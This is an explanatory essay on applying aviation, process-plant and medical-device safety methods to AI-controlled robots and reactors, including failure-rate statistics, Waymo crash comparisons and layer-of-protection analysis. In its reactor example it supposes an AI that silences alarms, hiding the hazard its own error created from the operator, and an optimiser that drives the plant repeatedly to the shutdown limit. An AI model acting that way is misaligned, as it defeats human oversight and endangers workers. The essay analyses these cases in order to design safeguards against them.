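# What aviation, industrial control and medical device safety teach about independent controls for AI-driven machines

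## The problem and the ideas the three industries share

An independent safety control is a device or procedure that keeps a machine from doing harm without relying on the controller that normally runs it. Aircraft, process plants and medical devices all use such controls, and their engineers have learned how to build them over decades, partly from accidents. In embodied AI, a trained model senses its surroundings and moves physical equipment. Nobody wrote down how this controller should behave, which raises the question of how much of the engineers' experience still applies.

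Consider a two-armed robot that packs boxes at a bench while a person works next to it. A vision-language-action model drives the arms. It takes in camera images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cups in the box", and outputs numbers that become movements. Machines close to this exist. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that does tight packing with a pair of Franka arms, and a smaller version that runs on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the smaller version's model card, reports success rates of up to 75.6 percent on one robot and 53.3 percent on another. Both robots were new to the model, which was trained further on each before these results.

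A model that controls a machine will sometimes be wrong, and some of its errors could hurt someone working nearby. Machine learning components can misread an instruction or report an object that is not there, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that either error could send a robot arm into a worker's space. Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved.

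Finishing a task doesn't prove that a robot acted safely either. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs of 18 models on tabletop tasks against limits that included contact force, the tilt of a carried object, and the movement of bystander objects, which the robot should have left alone. Fifteen of the models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but 18 to 28 percent of their runs broke at least one limit. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it stayed within the limits in only 72.0 percent of runs, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B. Some of the limits are tight (moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm counts as a violation) and the simulated scenes contained no people, so these figures are not injury rates.

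To stop the arm when the model is wrong, Google DeepMind mostly recommends safeguards outside the model. The card lists a separate reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and "hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms". Engineers use "functional safety" to mean safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when it is needed.

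### Hazards, failures and safe states

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. At the bench, the main hazard is an arm moving with force through space where the person's hands or head may be. This hazard is the same whether the model misread the scene, a joint sensor drifted or somebody typed the wrong instruction, so a protective device that acts directly on the hazard does not have to identify the cause.

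*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The report considers a system safe once its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level differs from one use to another, and engineers cannot set it alone.

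Failures can be random or systematic, and the difference matters a great deal for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Random failures come from wear and chance, as when a switch contact sticks or a sensor stops working. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and fit a second switch. A systematic failure comes from an error in the design or specification and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the packing model fails to detect a person in a dark apron against a dark wall, it will probably miss the next person in a dark apron too, and running a second copy of the model alongside it would do little to help.

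Engineers usually guard against systematic failure by writing a specification, tracing the code to it and reviewing both. The National Academies committee points out that a learned component has no such written specification. Its training examples serve as the specification, and they always leave gaps because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. The committee describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. No one had specified that, and a line-by-line review of the code would not have caught it.

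A safety function is a specific protective action with a defined trigger and result. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, divides it into detection, evaluation and reaction. On the bench, a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across the open side of the work area, would detect that someone had reached in. A fail-safe controller, built to detect its own faults, would evaluate the signal. Two contactors, heavy electrical switches in series, would then cut power to the motors, and the arm would stay off until a person reset it by hand. None of these steps depends on what the model was doing or why. Industrial robot standards already grade such functions by reliability, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 states the required grades explicitly, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial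 Robotics* (2026).

The chain ends in a safe state, a condition in which the machine does no harm. For an arm bolted to a bench that is power off, brakes on. (A walking robot falls over when the power goes, which makes its safe state a much harder matter.)

### The common pattern

The three industries use very different safety devices, but much of the reasoning behind them is the same. Process plants have shutdown sensors and valves that are separate from the ones that run the process. Some medical devices have hardware interlocks that work whatever the software does, and aircraft designers separate functions according to how much harm a failure would cause.

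Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, two specialists in critical computer systems, set that reasoning out in eight steps, using flight control as their example:

1. Describe the environment, including the people in it.
2. State what the system is to do there.
3. Look for hazards in the two together.
4. Write safety requirements that constrain the system and say what failure rates are acceptable.
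5. Check that those requirements really do remove or contain every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify it against the specification.
8. Put the whole justification into an assurance case.

Designers repeat the steps for each safeguard they add. For example, a fire in the electronics bay is a hazard, so they add fire suppression, and the failure of the fire suppression is then another hazard.

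Much of this work happens before anyone builds anything, and the accident record shows why. Bloomfield and Rushby report no modern aircraft accident that came from a failure at step 7, verification. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to step 5, the check on the requirements, and sometimes to earlier steps. Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. A guard added to a robot has a similar limit, because it covers only the hazards that somebody thought of.

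Designers separate protection from performance mainly to keep the part that needs high assurance small, because complexity breeds faults and high assurance is slow and expensive. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that they put the functions that remove or limit hazards into their own parts of the system, make those parts as simple as they can and shield them from everything else. The protective part can be simple because its job is easier. A robot needs a large model to work out how to pack a box of assorted cups, but checking that its gripper is inside a marked volume and below a set speed takes only a few sensors and some arithmetic. The standard example is a nuclear reactor, where a few readings of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to determine whether the core is within safe bounds, so the protection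 system needs no detailed account of what happens inside it.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bench, the top claim might be that the arm will not injure a person working there. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that nobody can reach the arm without crossing the light curtain and that the arm comes to rest before a hand can get from the curtain to the gripper. Measured stopping times would be evidence for the second of these. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case so complete that no credible new information would overturn it, and they want evidence for something useful, not just something measured. "We ran ten thousand packing jobs without a collision" is a measurement. To conclude from it that the arm will not hit anyone, we need a theory of why those jobs represent all the others, and we usually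 lack such a theory for a learned component.

The eight steps are hard to apply to learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby locate the general problem in steps 6 and 7, because nobody understands how such a component works well enough to specify it or to verify it in every circumstance. Foundation models, which are large models trained once and then put to many uses, also have a problem with steps 1 to 5, because their developers do not know the environment they will be used in. A vision-language-action model that can move to a new robot after a few hours of training is a foundation model, so the hazard analysis falls to whoever installs it at the bench.

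### Dependability and trustworthiness

There are two broad ways to respond. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish them by how much credit the safety argument takes for the learned component.

Under the dependability strategy, designers assume that the model may command any movement, so they base the safety case entirely on guards. These are simpler components that check or override the model, and engineers can assure them by conventional means. Under the trustworthiness strategy, designers try to assure the model itself through carefully chosen training data, testing, analysis and restrictions on what it may do. In the pure form of this strategy, the safety case rests on the model alone.

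Ding and colleagues applied a strict standard of dependability to their robot's onboard obstacle stop, which used lidar, a laser rangefinder. They left it running but gave it no weight in the safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was. By contrast, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a learned reasoning model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. The model does the job of a light curtain. It may do that job well, and it can cover situations a curtain cannot, but a benchmark result is a different kind of evidence from the failure rate that engineers can calculate for a certified curtain and its switches.

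Bloomfield and Rushby work near the dependability end, but they still think most real systems will fall somewhere between the two ends because of perception. A guard has to check the machine's actions against some picture of the world, and sometimes a crude picture is enough. A drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace needs only ordinary navigation equipment to enforce the boundary, and many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage". If the person at the bench stays on one side of a line and the arms stay on the other, the problem is nearly solved. But if the person has to pass cups to the robot by hand, the curtain trips at every handover. A guard that permits the handover has to distinguish a hand from a cup, which in practice requires a learned vision system, so the guard now has the same weakness it was meant to cover.

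Designers can therefore assure the guards that intervene crudely, but not the more selective ones. One solution is to change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of in traffic. The cup job could be changed in a similar way, by putting a tray between the person and the robot. Another solution is to layer the two kinds of guard. Nuclear plants usually have a control system, then a limitation system that nudges the plant back towards normal operation, and finally a shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, so the limitation system only has to make shutdowns rare and doesn't have to be proved to the highest standard.

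The middle of the spectrum is useful because evidence about a learned guard may be far too weak to show that nobody will get hurt, but good enough to show that the emergency stop will not trip forty times a shift. The designer can take a little credit for the learned guard, while the safety claim still depends on the simple guard behind it.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby did not think it feasible to assure trustworthy behaviour in most applications, though they welcomed the research. A year later they criticised the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they had examined for relying on weak testing and on adjusting the model, which they likened to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism does not fit Google DeepMind's robot model card, which advises adding protection in hardware.

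### The gap between two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee's main finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and have to reconcile them. The committee, whose account runs to the end of 2024, saw very little contact between the two groups. It also wrote that machine-learning researchers seemed ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that companies had already put systems in public places without ensuring the safety properties that protect people there.

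Frueh quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, while safety work focuses on the worst case, particularly where the system might hit a pedestrian or a worker. Training widens this gap because a model can lower its overall error by doing better on common scenes at the expense of rare ones, such as a person's head under the gripper. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers narrow the conditions of use until they can vouch for the system, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. General-purpose robot models are sold on their ability to work in many settings, but a hazard analyst would want those settings limited.

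The National Academies committee also lists technical obstacles. A learned model is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data and is poor at detecting such inputs. Its internals are too opaque to inspect for gaps, and small deliberate changes to an image can cause large errors. The committee thinks a system with learned perception has to accept uncertainty and respond to it, for example by slowing down and looking again, whereas engineers traditionally try to remove uncertainty from a design.

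Its remedies draw on both strategies above. The committee wants learned components with verified accuracy across all their intended conditions, a distant goal that concerns trustworthiness. It also wants systems designed on the assumption that those components will err, with other sensors and safeguards to catch the errors.

To show the size of the gap, the National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier's accuracy is measured per picture, while aviation's one in a billion is a rate of catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A wrong label can hurt someone only if a machine acts on it. Still, the committee's conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. Existing machine-learning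 methods cannot close a gap of this order alone, so the rest of the reliability has to come from the system around the model.

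## How reliable a dangerous machine must be, and what testing can show

Aviation regulators sort failures by how much harm each would do and allow lower rates for worse harm. The strictest limit, for catastrophic failures, is one in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets out the current US limits in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Each rate is an average per flight hour over the working lives of all aircraft of a type.

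| Class of failure | Worst effect on people on board or nearby | Allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

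Each rate applies to one failure condition, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and an aircraft has many of these.

The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be rare enough, and it also requires that no single failure can cause one. Designers must assume that any one component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. Failures that the designer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. By that rule, if two copies of the packing model both miss the worker in the dark apron, that is a single failure.

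The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that total by analysing every hazard and adding up the results proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It warns that the rates are not targets for accidents, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is worth little if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

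On this scale a robot that can injure one person at a time belongs in the hazardous class, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, while a driverless bus or a chemical plant could cause a catastrophe. But these rates suit the amount of flying that aircraft do. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the aircraft of one type make perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in total. A million robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would run for two billion hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ per hour they would seriously injure 200 people a year, and at 10⁻⁹ they would injure two. A popular robot may therefore need the stricter rate even though no single accident would be a catastrophe.

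### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose a machine fails dangerously at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn), which is about 5 percent when λn equals 3. After n failure-free hours, we can therefore rule out any rate above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If the machine fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 billion hours.

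It makes sense to give software a failure rate, even though programs do not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that a faulty program fails whenever certain inputs arrive, and that those inputs arrive more or less at random. The same is true of the packing model, because its blind spot is fixed but nobody knows which shift the dark apron will turn up on.

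Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years, and they thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

They also looked at whether developers could save time by extrapolating from how much a program improved with each bug fix. One program from an earlier experiment failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

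Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed is no faster than real operation, and the same is roughly true of a robot arm that continually corrects its movements. Developers can now make up for the shortage of copies by running huge numbers of simulated robots in parallel. The 3/n bound then describes the simulator, and applying it to a real workplace requires evidence that the simulator produces rare and awkward scenes about as often as the workplace does.

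Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with evidence. If we initially treat every failure rate as equally plausible, then after n hours without failure, the chance of t more is n/(n + t). A machine that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next year. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding grade. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that, according to the same standard, such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

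Suppose 10,000 packing robots each run 2,000 hours a year, and none has a serious failure in its first year. That makes 20 million robot-hours, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The true rate could still be as high as three serious failures a year across the fleet. The bound is 150 times higher than the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support that target, the company would need 150 years without a serious failure with the same fleet, or one such year with 1.5 million robots.

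The record is much closer to meeting the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour that aviation allows for hazardous failures, and another six months without a failure would be enough. But by then people would have spent 18 months working beside 10,000 robots. A trial before launch might involve 50 robots for a year, or 100,000 hours. If none failed, the bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 300 times higher than even the hazardous class allows.

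These calculations also rest on assumptions that favor the robots: that someone notices every serious failure, that the next customers' workplaces resemble the first ones, and that nobody changes the model. After an update, the earlier hours may no longer be good evidence of reliability.

### How conventional assurance makes up the difference

Regulators still certify aircraft systems at 10⁻⁹ because testing is only part of the evidence. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test a complex system exhaustively, so it looks for development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more harm a failure could do, the more rigorous this work has to be. By the time testing starts, the engineers have good reasons to believe that the system contains no dangerous fault. Engineers also combine separate layers of protection to increase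 reliability, as process plants do, but this works only if the layers fail independently.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain what such reasons are worth in test hours. Suppose the engineers are 95 percent confident that the system has no dangerous fault. That leaves a 5 percent chance that it does have one, and in that case they have no idea how often it would fail. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with the unknown rate by assuming whichever value gives the gloomiest forecast. If p is the confidence that there is no fault, and the system has just completed n clean hours, the chance of t more is

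[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)]

A very high failure rate λ would probably have shown up during the test, and a very low one will probably cause no trouble in the period ahead, so the worst value lies in between. If the engineers' starting confidence p is 0.95 and the period ahead t is ten times the test length n, the formula puts the chance of no failure in that period at about 0.96 or higher, whatever λ is. Bloomfield and Rushby turn this into a working rule that n hours without failure make another 10n likely. But most of the 0.96 comes from the engineers' confidence before the test. Someone who started with no opinion about the failure rate would put the chance at one in eleven after the same test.

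Even with a tenfold multiplier, a system that must operate for a billion hours needs 100 million hours of testing. Bootstrapping removes most of that testing by establishing confidence for one period at a time. Only a few aircraft of a new type are in service in the first year, so the makers need confidence for perhaps 10⁵ hours, which 10⁴ hours of testing will provide. Experience from the first year then provides confidence for the larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

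For the packing robots, 10⁴ hours means testing five machines for a year. If that year passed without a dangerous failure, the company could justify selling 50 robots, and another such year would justify 500. Growing tenfold each year, it could have 500,000 robots running a billion hours annually by the fifth year of sales. A single dangerous failure would invalidate the case for expanding, because it would prove that the fault everyone had discounted was present.

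Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that this reasoning may not apply to learned components. The 95 percent confidence has to come from knowing why a system behaves safely, and engineers lack that knowledge for a learned component. The guarantee depends heavily on p, the starting confidence. If p is 0.5, the guaranteed chance of ten times as many clean hours drops to about 0.6, and if p is zero, nothing is guaranteed. For a large vision-language-action model, p is probably close to zero. Few engineers would bet that such a model has no dangerous errors left, and they argue about how often those errors will matter. A light curtain and its switches can start with a high p, which is a good reason to rest the safety claim on them.

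### The evidence from driverless cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars and argued that test driving could not prove them safe before they went on sale. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. A driverless car would have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse than they are. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

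The public may expect driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold improvement would not be nearly enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby report wide agreement that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 25 mph, a thousandfold improvement means about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour, which is stricter than the aircraft figure. Demonstrating even the hundredfold target by mileage would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident.

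Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly the distance RAND described. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
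|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. They had about 180, where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and chance cannot explain a gap of that size. The mileage is also enough to show a difference in serious-injury crashes. The published rates imply about three, against 58 expected for human drivers. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine, that is still far fewer than 58.

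The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which its tables list as a 100 percent reduction, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The 3/n bound is about 0.35 per million miles, higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the clean record does not yet show that Waymo is better than Atlanta's drivers at avoiding serious injuries.

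Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate count of them. Even with no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 11 per billion miles, about the national human rate. The national rate is only a rough guide to the streets where these cars drive, because it covers all kinds of road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

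Trust in the comparison for less severe crashes depends partly on who counts them, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has done its own study. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that this result is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Both this study and Waymo's own comparison favour Waymo by a wide margin. The IIHS study found a smaller reduction, but it covers fewer miles and includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

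Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) raise a harder objection, that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people and people in old cars. On this view, the figures mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, which any new car could have. An insurance study by Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo partly answers this. It found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also complains that overall totals can work as publicity and play down unusual cases. Those cases matter a great deal to a hazard analyst, because a rare fault can keep recurring while the average stays excellent.

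Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, and the cities it serves get little snow. They are good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about a new release or a city with snowy winters. Waymo uses a safety case, not the mileage, to decide whether a new release is safe enough for the road, and checks that decision against the crash record afterwards.

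## Independent protection layers in process plants

Chemical engineers achieve very low accident rates without extremely reliable devices. They put several protective layers between a fault and an explosion, and each layer may fail one time in ten or one time in a hundred. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances. A few modest devices can therefore provide a level of reliability that nobody could build into a single device or confirm by testing it.

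A hypothetical reactor makes resin from two liquids. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so if the cooling can't remove heat fast enough, temperature and pressure rise by themselves until the vessel bursts. Engineers call this a runaway. In this example, an AI optimiser adjusts the reactor's target temperature, or set-point, every few minutes to get more resin from the same feed.

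### From process design to emergency response

Protection starts with process design. Designers can choose a smaller vessel, dilute the reactants, or heat the reactor with water that never gets hot enough to start a runaway reaction. These measures have no sensor that can fail and no setting that software can change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, repeats the order of preference in IEC 61508: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

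The next layer is the ordinary control system, which holds the reactor at its set-point temperature by opening and closing the coolant valve. It runs continuously and corrects most disturbances before anyone notices them. If it fails to correct one and the temperature reaches, say, 180 °C, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the feed.

At 195 °C, the safety instrumented system stops the feed and opens the emergency cooling. That is its only function, and it has its own temperature sensors, logic and valves. Designers usually fit these valves with springs that drive them to the safe position if the power or compressed air fails. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, applies the general rules of IEC 61508 to the people who design and run plants.

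If the pressure still rises, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the contents escape to a catch tank. The valve uses no electricity or software. It must be big enough for a foaming runaway mixture, which needs a much larger opening than vapour does.

Emergency response is the last layer. Containment walls, water sprays, fire crews and evacuation limit the harm after the vessel has burst. They can't prevent the burst, so engineers leave them out when they estimate how often a vessel will burst.

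### What counts as independent

Most safeguards in a process plant do not qualify as independent protection layers. To qualify, a safeguard must be able to stop a particular accident on its own, which means detecting it, acting in time and having enough capacity. It must work regardless of what started the accident or what the other layers do. It must also cut the risk at least tenfold, and the owner must be able to show through tests and records that it still does.

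Safeguards most often fall short on independence. If the control system and the alarm read the same temperature sensor, and that sensor drifts 20 degrees low, the control system overheats the reactor and the alarm stays silent. An analyst who counted both as layers would be counting one sensor twice. (Layers can also share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a way in for an attacker.)

If a plant's ordinary control system was not built to the safety standards, IEC 61511 allows designers to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective action it performs, however good its record. They also may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Control systems are complicated and engineers adjust them constantly, so a long clean record may come from a configuration that is no longer in use.

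Operators usually get the same tenfold credit, but only under certain conditions. The alarm has to come from equipment that still works after the original fault. The operator needs written instructions for responding, practice in following them, and enough time to act, which analysts often put at ten minutes or more. The same person cannot count as two layers, for example by approving a change and then answering the alarm it sets off.

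### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers combine these credits in a layer of protection analysis, a method that the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by each independent layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ …

The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the owner has decided to tolerate. If the result is higher, the plant needs another layer or a better one. A vessel can burst for several reasons, such as a failed coolant pump or the wrong feed, and each cause needs its own calculation.

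Companies often use the gap between the two frequencies to decide how reliable the safety instrumented system must be. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with separate scales for functions that act rarely and functions that act often.

| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
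| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

"Rare" means no more than once a year.

For a function that acts rarely, the probability of failure on demand depends heavily on testing. A shutdown valve that has rusted open looks exactly like a healthy one until somebody tries to close it. If such hidden failures happen at a rate λ and the crew tests the valve at intervals of T, a failure will on average occur halfway between two tests and last for T/2. The fraction of time for which the valve is useless is therefore about

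PFD ≈ λT/2

If a safety function has one hidden failure per hundred years and is tested every year, its average probability of failure on demand is about 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve that probability. The approximation works when the failure rate multiplied by the test interval (λT) is small and the tests find every fault.

The formula covers only random failures. If an engineer makes a systematic error, such as setting the shutdown temperature too high, the valve will pass every test and still close too late. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for how carefully people specify, design and check the function, with stricter requirements at each higher level.

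### An AI that sets reactor temperatures

The AI might choose a set-point that would start a runaway reaction if nothing intervened, perhaps because it has misjudged how active a new batch of catalyst is. Suppose the owner will tolerate a burst reactor from this cause no more than once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year. The figures below are illustrative, though the credits for the operator and the relief valve are typical.

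| Event or layer | Value used | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses a dangerous set-point | 1 per year | Assumed |
| Control system | 1 (no credit) | It carries out the AI's instruction |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | Separate sensor, written response, enough time |
| Safety instrumented system | 0.005 | One hidden failure per century, yearly test |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Sized for a runaway and regularly inspected |
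| Burst reactor | 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year | Product of the above |

The result is half the limit, so the design passes. The control system gets no credit because it delivers whatever temperature the AI requests. It could get some credit if engineers programmed it with a fixed set-point ceiling that the AI could not change, and if the alarm did not depend on the same equipment.

The AI can be fairly unreliable in this design. The owner only needs to show that it makes a dangerous choice no more than once a year, which requires three reactor-years without such a choice under the 3/n rule for failure-free testing. A company with ten similar reactors could gather this evidence in about four months. It would have to count every dangerous set-point, including those that an operator or the safety system caught, and start again after a significant update to the model. This test is still practical, whereas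 showing directly that the AI causes a burst less than once in 100,000 years would take 300,000 reactor-years.

### Two ways the sum breaks

The owner might also want the AI to manage the alarms, because operators complain about nuisance alarms and the AI could silence them. But if the AI has wrongly determined that the reactor can withstand 200 °C today, it will probably also classify an alarm at 180 °C as a nuisance. The same error would then cause the hazard and hide it from the operator, who could no longer count as an independent layer.

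Without that credit, the estimate rises tenfold to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, five times the limit. To compensate, the safety instrumented system would need a PFD of 0.001, on the border of SIL 3. Testing it every ten weeks instead of every year would bring the calculated PFD down to that level, but a SIL 3 function usually needs duplicate sensors and valves too. Wiring the 180 °C alarm to a separate panel that the AI cannot access costs much less.

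Operators can also become less reliable as a protection layer even when the alarm stays independent. Suppose a second model checks the reactor for anomalies once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check in 10,000. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the operator gets about 53 false alarms. If there is one real emergency a year, an operator who has learned from experience will expect the next alarm to be false. For this reason, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

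In the second case, the AI does not interfere with the alarms but repeatedly triggers the safety system. Yield rises with temperature, so if the AI's objective omits the cost of a shutdown, the best set-point may be just below the shutdown temperature. Small disturbances then push the reactor past that temperature, say 20 times a year. The original analysis assumed that operators would deal with nine in ten dangerous set-points, leaving one demand on the safety system every ten years.

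A PFD of 0.005 no longer describes the system in these conditions. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, the rate at which one of them finds the system already failed is

λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

When demands are rare, this rate is almost the same as the ordinary product, D × λT/2. The rate approaches λ as demands become frequent, because nearly every hidden failure then meets a demand before the next test.

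| Demands per year | Ordinary product, D × 0.005 | Actual rate of failed shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.0095 |

At 20 demands a year, the ordinary product overstates the danger about tenfold. An analyst who never updates the original estimate makes a worse mistake by understating it. With the relief valve taken into account, the reactor would burst about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, almost ten times the limit and 19 times the figure in the safety file. The hardware has not changed, but its failure rate of one per century, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, qualifies only for SIL 1 on the scale for frequent demands.

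IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual number of demands on the shutdown system with the number they assumed, so a plant that follows it should discover within months that the AI is causing more than expected. The remedy is to narrow the AI's operating range by setting a fixed ceiling some way below the shutdown temperature. Penalizing shutdowns in the AI's objective would probably help too, but the demand rate would then depend on how well the model had learned to avoid them.

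### What the authorities advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published joint guidance stating that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The guidance's reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false data, which could lead operators to run equipment unsafely.

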